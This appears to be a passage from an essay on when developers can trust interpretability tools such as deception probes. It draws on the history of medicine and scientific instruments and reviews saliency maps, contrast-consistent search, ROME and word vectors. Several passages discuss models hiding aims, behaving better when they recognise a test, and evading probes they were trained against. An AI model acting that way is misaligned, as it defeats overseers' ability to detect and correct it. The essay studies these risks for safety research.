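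People who want explanations can fairly cite this case. If the Admiralty had known what cured scurvy, it would have known that heat, storage and the kind of fruit mattered and that acidity did not. But Chick and colleagues found the mistake by comparing the two juices, a decade before researchers identified vitamin C in 1928. A comparison on two long voyages in the 1860s might have found it too. The Admiralty saw no need for one because the accepted theory implied that the change was harmless. Developers face the same decision about whether to test again when they compress a model or train it a little further and keep using the old probe. If nobody can explain why the probe works, the safe policy is to retest it after every change, including changes that seem irrelevant.

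### Microscopes and thermometers

People could often check the results of a scientific instrument only by using other instruments. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking considered why biologists believe what they see through a microscope. Few of them know the physics of how the image forms, and people trusted microscopes before Ernst Abbe worked out much of that physics in the 1870s.

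Part of Hacking's answer is that biologists act on what they see. They push a fine needle into a cell, inject a fluid, and watch it enter. They also find the same structures with instruments that work on unrelated principles. For example, small dense bodies in blood platelets appear in the same places under an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. If the bodies were not real, two different physical processes would have to produce the same false pattern by coincidence.

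Microscopists can also check a microscope by looking at something they made themselves. Technicians draw a grid with a letter in each square, shrink it photographically until it is too small to see with the naked eye, and make a tiny metal copy. The grid and its letters reappear under the microscope. Interpretability researchers can test their tools in the same way on models with planted secret aims.

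Agreement between instruments is good evidence only if they don't share a source of error. From the 1950s, biologists using electron microscopes reported folded structures inside bacteria, which they named mesosomes. Many laboratories confirmed them. In the 1970s researchers realised that the chemicals used to prepare the specimens were producing the structures, which were largely missing from bacteria prepared by rapid freezing. The laboratories had used separate microscopes but prepared their specimens in similar ways. Two deception probes fitted to the same labelled transcripts could likewise agree because of a flaw in those transcripts. Agreement is stronger evidence when the tools are built on different principles, like those Anthropic combined in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

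Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, studied a harder problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A mercury thermometer assumes a rule of the form

temperature = f(height of the mercury)

To test the rule, scientists need to know the true temperature, but they can't measure it without a thermometer they already trust.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress in judging thermometers without a theory of what temperature is. He required thermometers of the same type to agree with one another, since two that give different readings in the same bath cannot both be right. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, where their makers had set the scale, but differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when Regnault changed the density of the air, so they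 became the better standard. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, developed a theoretical definition of temperature around the same time and in the following years.

Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration. People begin with a rough standard, build an instrument that mostly agrees with it, then use the instrument to correct the standard. People could tell by touch that early thermometers roughly worked. Thermometers then showed that touch can be wrong, for example when the same water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a warm one.

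Developers could apply Regnault's test to deception probes by training several on different kinds of lies and comparing their scores on new transcripts. If the probes disagreed, either some of them would not be measuring deception in general or there would be no single property to measure. Boxo and colleagues found dozens of deception directions, which makes the second possibility serious. Agreement would be encouraging but less conclusive, since all the probes might respond to the same shortcut.

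### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give the argument from track records a general form. They are concerned with computer simulations that involve too many steps for anyone to check. Their theory, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs:

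if a person's belief in *p* results from *m*, and *m* is a reliable computer simulation, then the belief is justified

Goldman's illustration is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes another good cup likely tomorrow, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. The difficulty is to know which kind of machine one has, and Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence:

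- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result
- the history of successes and failures with similar techniques
- expert knowledge

Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy illustrate robustness. One tracked individual people and the other whole populations. Their predictions of when the epidemic would peak were very close, but the population model's estimate of the share of people infected was 5 to 10 percent higher. Researchers therefore have better grounds for trusting the predicted timing than the predicted size.

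Durán and Formanek also want reasons to trust the checks themselves, which Goldman's theory does not require. They admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. Their version of the theory lets people trust a method without seeing how it works, but it requires much more than a good score.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. The network reached about 95 percent accuracy on more than 1,850 photographs. When they retrained it on random labels, accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that it had not merely memorised the photographs. Durán still argues that nobody is justified in believing its classifications, because facial traits alone are no basis for calling somebody a criminal. A control with random labels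 can't expose a shortcut that correlates with the real labels, such as a difference in the circumstances in which the two sets of photographs were taken.

In that example, background knowledge was enough to reject an impressive result. Researchers know much less about how a language model might represent deception, so they are less likely to notice when a probe's success is too good to be true.

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, objects that an artefact's reliability depends indispensably on its internal features, so external evidence can't replace knowledge of them. This objection is stronger under new conditions than familiar ones. A cook can learn from use that an oven runs hot, but needs to know how the oven is built to predict how a change in voltage will affect it.

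Hatherley (2025) points out in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that a system has no single level of reliability. It may do better than doctors across the whole population but worse among patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over the other. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions has the same problem.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, add that the theory does not specify how reliable a process must be. They think the threshold depends on the moral stakes. They also treat the user as part of the process whose reliability matters. If a rescue robot's screen displays "door, 100%", a novice may feel certain there is a door, while somebody who knows the system's limits will be more careful. A probe score can mislead people in the same way, even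 if the probe is as accurate as its developers claim.

### How far AI models resemble patients and instruments

All these arguments depend on the next case being like the earlier ones. Durán and Formanek make this explicit, inferring only that a process reliable in one situation will probably be reliable in a similar one. Aspirin met this condition easily, because human bodies changed very little during the century in which doctors used it without knowing how it worked. AI models change faster, since developers replace them within months. Anthropic's steering vectors led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to misbehave in some tests, but similar steering had little effect on misbehaviour in Claude Opus 4.5.

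A better medical comparison for a change of model may be the step from animals to people. London notes that results in animals don't reliably predict effects in humans, which is part of why so many promising drugs fail. Successive models from one company probably resemble each other more than mice resemble people, but nobody has a good measure of how much more.

Medical AI already has a milder form of this problem. Hatherley describes how a diagnostic system can get worse when a hospital changes its record-keeping software, when wealthier people move into the area, or when news of a celebrity's illness changes the mix of patients. Updating the system can help, but the new version may give a different diagnosis for identical data, and the new diagnosis is not always the correct one. Doctors who had learned when to trust the old version may also make more mistakes until they adjust.

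Developers can repeat their tests more easily than doctors can. A new round of the heart trial would have taken months and risked lives, whereas researchers can rerun a probe on a new model quickly and harm nobody. London's approach therefore still works when developers replace models rapidly, for tasks where people can check the answers, such as picking out transcripts that contain known kinds of lies. It requires fresh tests on each model, and the scurvy case is a good reason to run them even when the change looks minor.

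The 755 treated patients in the heart trial were different people, so their results gave researchers a reasonable basis for predicting what would happen to the next patient. A thousand transcripts from one model all come from the same weights, so they can provide strong evidence about that model but little about its successor.

The trial's warning about proxies applies even more strongly to AI. Doctors discovered their mistake because they could count deaths. Developers can count how often a model mentions tests, but they have no such count of hidden aims. They may have only a proxy, like the premature beats, and no way to find out whether suppressing it did any good.

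A model may recognise a test and behave better because of it, whereas a patient's body does not respond to a drug trial in this way. Patients' expectations can affect how they feel, but doctors can deal with this by not telling them who is receiving the placebo. Comparing treated and untreated groups doesn't help with a model that behaves unusually well in both. Antibiotics are a closer precedent, because bacteria evolve resistance and a drug with an excellent record can stop working. Developers who train a model against a probe's signal put similar pressure on the model to evade the probe. Schmidt and Blatt note that Durán and Formanek's four sources of evidence are also problematic when somebody may be trying to defeat the system.

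The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that belief in the reliability of deep learning cannot rest on the same grounds as belief in either instruments or experts. Even so, Hacking's reasons for trusting microscopes apply here better than an argument from past success does, because researchers can intervene on the model they plan to use and compare independent tools on it, without assuming that it resembles earlier models. If the model may behave differently in tests, they also need to apply the tools to its activations from real use. Regnault's method still works for properties with clear examples that people can recognise, such as false statements about known facts. It offers little help with aims that nobody has yet observed in any model, because researchers would have no way to tell whether several tools that agree are all wrong.

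## Methods that later analysis overturned or narrowed

Interpretability has examples similar to the heart drugs and the lime juice. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier. Contrast-consistent search is meant to extract a language model's knowledge without using labelled answers. ROME edits single facts in a model's weights. All three impressed researchers at first, but later work either overturned them or narrowed the claims people could make for them.

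### Saliency maps

A saliency map gives each pixel of an image a score for how much it matters to a classifier's output, such as its score for "cat". The simplest map is the gradient:

map(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here *x* is the image and *S* is the score for the class. A large value at a pixel means a small change there would change the score a lot. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the output through the layers.

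Gradient maps tend to look like noise. Guided backpropagation, introduced in 2014, produces much cleaner maps by changing one step of the gradient calculation. Many networks contain ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. When gradients pass back through a ReLU, guided backpropagation also replaces the negative gradients with zero. In the resulting map of a cat photo, the cat stands out sharply from its background. People expect a classifier that recognises cats to respond to the cat, so these maps seemed to show that the method worked.

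Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained photo classifier's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output, and redrew the maps after each step. Gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, a coarser method based on the last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same even when the network had lost everything it had learned.

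A second test used networks trained to memorise shuffled labels. The networks matched those labels on more than 95 percent of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images. An edge detector, which uses no model, produces strikingly similar pictures.

Integrated gradients, another popular method, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. A bird's outline was still visible in the map after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, lost their relation to those in the original map almost immediately. Anyone comparing the maps by eye would probably have missed this.

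Nie, Zhang and Patel had explained the problem with guided backpropagation a few months earlier in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018). They proved that, in a simple convolutional network with random weights, the method approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class the user asks about.

A small example shows why. A convolutional network compares each patch of the image with many filters, which are lists of weights. A filter is active if its product with the patch is positive. The gradient adds up the active filters, each multiplied by a weight from the next layer. Suppose the patch is (1, 0) and four filters are active:

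| Filter | Weight in next layer | Added to gradient | Added by guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| (1, −2) | +1 | (1, −2) | (1, −2) |
| (1, 2) | −1 | (−1, −2) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Total | | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

A filter is active only if it points partly towards the patch. In the ordinary gradient, positive and negative weights cancel out this shared direction. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights, so the weighted sum of the filters points in the same direction as the patch. In a real random network the cancellation is imperfect, so the gradient map looks like noise.

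The proof requires independent random weights and many filters, roughly 1,000 if each covers three by three pixels in three colours. Trained networks don't have independent random weights. For them, Nie and colleagues argue approximately that guided backpropagation copies only the image patches that the trained filters let through, such as those containing edges, and that the copy is nearly the same for every class. They checked this by altering a photo of a panda very slightly so that a trained network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided map hardly changed.

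Integrated gradients and a related method called SHAP had a more principled defence because their scores satisfy two mathematical requirements. The scores are complete, meaning they add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a reference, such as a black image or the average over the training data. They are also linear, so if the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each part of the input, each part's score depends only on its own function. Researchers relied on such scores in medicine, for example by taking a score near zero in a study of clinical trials to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

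Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that these requirements do not support that kind of inference. Suppose somebody uses a complete and linear score to decide whether raising one part of the input would raise or lower the output. Sensitivity is the rate at which the decision is right for models of one kind, and specificity is the rate for the other kind. Taking the worst case over all models of each kind,

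specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip does equally well, with both at 0.5.

The reason is easiest to see in models with a single input, *x*. Model A outputs *x*. Model B outputs 3*x* up to *x* = 0.5 and 2 − *x* after that. Suppose the input is 1 and the reference is 0. Both models output 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the input a score of 1 in each model. But a small increase in the input raises A's output and lowers B's. Linearity extends the example to one input among many.

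The key condition is that the class of possible models must include functions made of straight pieces, as the class of ReLU networks does. The reference must also lie partly outside the range of changes the user asks about. Most of these methods give the right answer for a purely linear model.

A worst-case theorem does not show whether ordinary trained networks behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, which the researchers proved reliable for small enough changes, did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets, but no method did so on images.

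Gradients and GradCAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, but passing shows only that a map depends on the model, not that people can draw the right conclusions from it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it directly by running the model on many altered inputs. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect, without false alarms, more than 90 percent of the cases in which a small change to ten pixels noticeably affects the output, provided the output can't change too abruptly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual inputs can fail even on very simple functions if some inputs are correlated, but that scores for groups of inputs can succeed.

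Researchers still develop saliency methods, and some now test them for this failure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, randomises the layers of its image classifier one after another and reports that its saliency maps change substantially.

### Contrast-consistent search

A language model may write something false even when its activations contain the right answer, for instance by imitating a common misconception. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to recover the right answer from the activations alone. They wanted to avoid labels because people may not know the answers to the questions that matter most.

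Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". The researchers record the model's activations for both and subtract the average of each group, so that the difference between the words "Yes" and "No" does not dominate. They then train a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true, *p⁺* for the "Yes" version and *p⁻* for the "No" version. Training minimises

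loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The first part rewards consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 to everything. The second part prevents this by rewarding confidence. If *p⁺* is 0.9 and *p⁻* is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth has this consistent structure and that few other features in a language model would. Their results seemed to bear this out:

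| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers, adjusted for bias towards one answer | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7% |

These are averages over ten datasets and five models. A CCS probe trained on product reviews also did well on unrelated tasks, averaging 71.8 percent accuracy. In another test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS's rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8. This looked like evidence that CCS could recover knowledge from a model whose output was misleading, but Burns and colleagues noted that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the added text may have lowered its accuracy simply by being unusual.

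Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. Take any feature *h* that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe output *p⁺* = *h* and *p⁻* = 1 − *h*:

- If h = 1, then p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0. The loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + 0² = 0.
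- If h = 0, then p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1. The loss is [0 − (1 − 1)]² + 0² = 0.

The loss can't be lower than zero, so this probe is perfect by the method's own standard. CCS answers a question by averaging *p⁺* and 1 − *p⁻*, which here gives *h*, so the probe would answer "Yes" to every question with an even number of letters. A second theorem shows that, once a small bias in the original formula is corrected, any probe with an imperfect score can be converted into one that gives an arbitrary set of answers with exactly the same loss.

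The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them. To follow *h*, a probe has to give opposite outputs for the two versions of each question, and the activations may not allow that. Finding out what CCS learns in practice required experiments.

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" describes experiments that added distractions to the prompts and trained 50 probes each, from different random starting points. The first experiment asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, the level of guessing. Many of the contrast-consistent search (CCS) probes identified the added word with 100 percent accuracy.

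A more realistic version of the experiment added to each review the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. CCS predicted Alice's opinion and largely ignored the review. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not represent Alice's beliefs. The probes could only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt.

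In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but did not give her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on companies and did well on other topics. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting points, so nothing in the method favoured the right answer over Alice's.

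The probes' results depended on the prompt even without a distraction. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the probes were more accurate when the model was told to interpret each question literally. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this instruction should not have mattered if the probes had been detecting what the model knew.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. In the original datasets, that feature often corresponded to the right answer. The accuracy that Burns and colleagues measured is therefore real, but it does not support the claim that the method finds knowledge, especially in unfamiliar settings where another feature might be more prominent.

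Contrast pairs have held up better than the CCS loss. Farquhar and colleagues think the pairs may still be useful, and probes trained on them with labels worked well throughout their experiments. But labels require someone to know the right answers, which CCS was supposed to avoid. Researchers have since continued to look for methods without labels. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) acknowledges that the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge, even after the difference between the two prompt endings has been removed.

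### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a language model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle, and then tried to change the fact there. To find it they used causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record every activation.
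2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one clean activation, at a single token and layer.

The effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If restoring one activation recovers much of the lost probability, that activation presumably carries information about the fact.

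Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). On average, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this recovery came from the MLPs rather than attention. The researchers proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recognise a subject and look up what the model knows about it.

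Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats a matrix *W* inside one MLP as a memory. A list of numbers *k* that represents the subject acts as a key, and the product *Wk* is the value stored under it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers compute its key *k\** by averaging over several texts that end with its name. They then search for a value *v\** that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing what kind of thing it takes the Space Needle to be. In simplified form, the edit is

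new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*) k\*ᵀ / (k\*·k\*)

Multiplying the new matrix by *k\** gives *Wk\** + (*v\** − *Wk\**) = *v\**, as intended. A key at right angles to *k\** still retrieves its old value, because its dot product with *k\** is zero. The added matrix is a single column times a single row, which makes it a rank-one matrix. The full formula also uses statistics from Wikipedia text to reduce interference with other facts.

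The edits worked very well. The researchers inserted 7,500 false facts and measured how often the model preferred the new answer, whether the change carried over to paraphrases, and whether similar subjects kept their true answers:

| Method | New fact | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary further training of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
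| MEND, a network trained to make edits | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Edits also worked best, on average, in the middle layers and at the last token of the subject, where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked the same connection one fact at a time. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit at layer 6 should work best for facts that tracing locates at layer 6. They tested 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. At layer 6, where ROME edits this model by default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and its successor, MEMIT, usually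 edit, yet both methods could change them.

The earlier agreement between averages was therefore misleading. If tracing places most facts near layer 6, and editing layer 6 works for almost any fact, both averages will peak there, even though the edit may work as well for a fact that tracing places at layer 16.

Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and that adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent. But there was little variation within most layers for tracing to explain, because ROME succeeded more than 96 percent of the time at every layer tested except the last. Still, the researchers report similar results for other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets.

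They then tried to make tracing results predict editing success by making the editing task more like tracing. In one version, they added noise to the subject and edited the weights to bring back the true answer. Tracing predicted success somewhat here, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

None of this shows that tracing locates information incorrectly, and Hase and colleagues consider it a reasonable method for that purpose. But they reject the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. One plausible reason the assumption fails is that each layer adds its output to a running total, so an edit in one layer can override information that comes from another.

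Researchers still use ROME to edit models, sometimes without causal tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in language models, applies ROME at a software package's default layer without causal tracing. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes ROME as a prominent method and uses the distinctive rank-one pattern of its edits to identify which layer somebody has edited. Barez and colleagues include knowledge editing among the ways interpretability could support safety.

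The failed explanation still matters when a developer wants to remove dangerous knowledge. A developer who wants a corrected answer can test whether the model gives it, but one who wants to remove knowledge might wrongly infer from a successful edit that the old information is gone. Hase and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that inference, since an edit can succeed without changing the layers where tracing finds the fact.

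### Which failures needed a proof

Experiments could have revealed all of these problems without any theory. Before the two 2018 papers on guided backpropagation, other researchers had noticed that its maps barely changed when they chose a different class to explain. Running the method on a network with random weights is an equally simple test. People missed the fault for as long as they judged the maps by how convincing they looked.

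The original CCS paper contained the decisive comparison. Burns and colleagues also tried taking the direction along which the two versions of each question differed most, a standard statistical technique that ignores consistency. Its average accuracy was 70.1 percent, only 1.1 points below CCS. They took this as a sign that truth is easy to find in the activations, but it also suggested that the consistency loss contributed little.

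Experiments were enough to show that ROME's success does not confirm its explanation. Researchers had often checked that they had located a behaviour by editing the suggested place and seeing whether the behaviour changed. Hase and colleagues point out that this check omits the obvious comparison with editing somewhere else.

The proofs were more useful for deciding whether a method could be repaired. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem rules out a reference that makes integrated gradients reliable in general for any flexible class of models. Their experiments showed only that changing the reference changed the results, so a user might have kept searching for a better one. Neither better training nor more data can make the CCS loss score truth better than a feature that fits it equally well, though someone who only saw CCS fail might have blamed either. The proof about CCS does not exclude the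 possibility that a different loss would work. However, Farquhar and colleagues expect that new consistency requirements would still struggle to separate what a model knows from what it represents some character as believing, since a character's beliefs can be consistent too.

Nie and colleagues also used their theory to predict a failure. An older method, DeconvNet, had passed the test on their simplest random network, where it produced noise. They predicted that it would start to reproduce the image if the network had a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small region. When they added one, a recognisable image appeared. Its success on the simpler network would not have given any reason to expect this.

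These cases don't show that a method is safer when it has an explanation. Integrated gradients, CCS and ROME all had a plausible rationale, and in each case people drew conclusions from it that later work contradicted. ROME supports the pragmatists best, because it could change answers whether or not its rationale was right. The accuracy of CCS didn't depend on its rationale either, but the hope that it would work on questions nobody could answer depended on that rationale being right.

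A proof has the clearest advantage over experiments on questions that people cannot answer. Each of the experiments relied on a known answer, such as the sentiment of a review or a fact the researchers had inserted, and there would be no such check on a probe for these questions. The theorem about CCS still applies to them because it depends only on the formula for the loss.

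## Methods that later analysis supported

Researchers have found good reasons why some previously unexplained methods work. Word vectors, forerunners of the activations in today's language models, could solve analogies years before researchers derived that ability from how the vectors were trained. Probes and steering vectors now have partial derivations too, but these cover much less of what developers use the tools for.

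### Word vectors

A word vector is a list of a few hundred numbers that stands for one word. Word2vec, a method that Google researchers introduced in 2013, learns these vectors from a large body of text by adjusting each word's vector to predict the words near it. In the best-known example, from *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen".

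In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) tested word vectors on questions such as "Germany is to Berlin as France is to what?" Their most accurate model of single words answered 61 percent correctly from a vocabulary of 692,000 words, although they had not trained it with labels for capital cities. The search for answers excluded the words in the question, which removed some likely wrong answers.

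The explanation came a year later. In word2vec's most popular version, each word has a vector *w*, and each neighbouring word has a context vector *c*. For every real pair of neighbours in the text, training also draws *k* random pairs, and it adjusts *w·c* to be high for real pairs and low for random ones. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, wrote the training objective for a single pair as

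observed × log σ(w·c) + k × expected × log σ(−w·c)

Here "observed" is how often the pair occurs, "expected" is how often it would occur by chance, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of the product:

w·c = log(observed / expected) − log k

The first term is the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of association that language researchers already used. Word2vec was therefore compressing a table of PMI values, with a row for each word and a column for each neighbour.

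A small table is enough to produce an analogy. Suppose a text contains these counts:

| Word | Near "he" | Near "she" | Near "throne" | Near "farm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| woman | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| king | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| queen | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

Every row and column adds up to 100 and the whole table to 400, so chance alone would put 100 × 100 / 400 = 25 in each cell. With *k* = 1, a count of 40 becomes log(40/25) = 0.47 and a count of 10 becomes log(10/25) = −0.92. Using the rows as vectors,

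- king = (0.47, −0.92, 0.47, −0.92)
- man = (0.47, −0.92, −0.92, 0.47)
- woman = (−0.92, 0.47, −0.92, 0.47)
- king − man + woman = (−0.92, 0.47, 0.47, −0.92)

The last line is exactly the row for "queen" because "he" is four times as common near "king" as near "queen", and also four times as common near "man" as near "woman". The ratios match in the other columns too. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) examines this condition, which requires the ratios to match at least roughly for every word in the vocabulary.

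If the text also included a lot of chess commentary, "queen" might appear equally often near "he" and "she", 25 times each. The ratio for "he" would then be 1.6 for the royal pair but still 4 for the other pair. The arithmetic would miss the vector for "queen" by 0.92 in the first column and 0.47 in the second, and a word such as "princess" might be closer to the result. Words that never occur near each other cause another problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

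Levy and Goldberg also assumed that the vectors are long enough for every product *w·c* to take its best value. This holds in the example, where each vector has four numbers and the table has four columns, but real vectors have a few hundred numbers for many thousands of columns. They can therefore only approximate the table, and the derivation does not determine which approximation training will find. Levy and Goldberg reported that the standard way of compressing the table did worse on analogies than word2vec, and suspected that this was because word2vec gives more weight to frequent pairs.

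Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, filled most of this gap. They replaced word2vec's loss with a simpler formula that is nearly the same when the vectors are small, then solved the training process exactly. The solution compresses a different table, whose entries in the simplest case are

(observed − expected) / (average of observed and expected)

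In the example, this turns 40 into 0.46 and 10 into −0.86, which is close to the PMI values. But a pair that never occurs gets −2 instead of minus infinity, so rare pairs can't dominate the approximation. Karkada and colleagues compared vectors of 200 numbers for 10,000 words, all based on the same two billion tokens of Wikipedia:

| Source of the vectors | Analogies solved |
|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% |
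| Compressing the PMI table | 8.4% |
| Compressing the PMI table with negative values set to zero | 50.6% |
| Compressing the new table | 66.3% |

The new theory also predicts that during training the vectors learn the patterns in the table one at a time, strongest first. On Wikipedia, the first three correspond to biography, government and geography. The predicted timing closely matched measurements with the simplified loss, and word2vec itself behaved similarly. As the vectors get longer, they first capture more of what a relation's word pairs have in common, then increasingly pick up noise. How far the common part stands out from the noise roughly predicts which kinds of analogy the vectors will solve.

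Karkada and colleagues assume the simplified loss, a particular weighting of word pairs, very small starting values and smooth training on the whole text at once. They also use one vector for each word where word2vec uses two, and they have not yet fully proved their argument for random starting values. Even so, their explanation is the most useful in this section, because researchers can calculate good vectors from counts alone and know which conditions to check when an analogy fails. The 2014 derivation was correct under its assumptions, but using it to build vectors of practical length would have given poor results.

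### Directions in language models

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to models that predict the next token, in a simplified setting where concepts again emerge as the main patterns in the training statistics. The theory is less complete for full language models. Victor Veitch, a statistician at the University of Chicago, called the linear representation hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" in a 2023 talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, and said he had soon moved from asking whether it was true to asking what it meant.

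People use the hypothesis to mean that word pairs such as king and queen differ in a constant direction, that a linear probe can detect a concept, or that adding a vector can change one concept without changing others. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, showed how these claims are connected. A language model's last step multiplies the final activation *λ* by a vector *γ* for each possible next token, then converts the products into probabilities. It follows that

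log[P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

If the difference between "queen" and "king" points in the same direction as the difference between "woman" and "man", that direction predicts the choice in both pairs, so it works as a linear probe. Park and colleagues also prove that if a concept has a constant direction among the activations, moving along it raises the odds of that concept without changing the odds of unrelated ones. For example, this could make "queen" more likely than "king" without making French more likely than English.

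The direction used to detect a concept (the probe direction) is usually different from the direction used to change it (the steering direction). Under further assumptions, the steering direction is the probe direction multiplied by the inverse covariance of the token vectors. This supports the earlier evidence that a good probe need not be a good steering vector.

The theory also implies a problem with comparing directions by the angle between them. Multiplying the first entry of every token vector by 10 and dividing the first entry of every final activation by 10 would change the angles but leave all the products, and therefore the model's outputs, the same. Training on next-token prediction can't determine these angles by itself, so a small angle between two directions doesn't show that they represent similar concepts. Park and colleagues propose a different measure of angle, under which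 concepts that can vary independently should be at right angles.

The researchers tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, using 27 concepts such as male and female, singular and plural, and French and Spanish. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between matched words lined up with a common direction much better than the differences between random words did. The French–Spanish direction, which they computed only from word pairs, also distinguished random French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones. When they steered the model's continuation of "Long live the" towards female, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" fell out of the top five.

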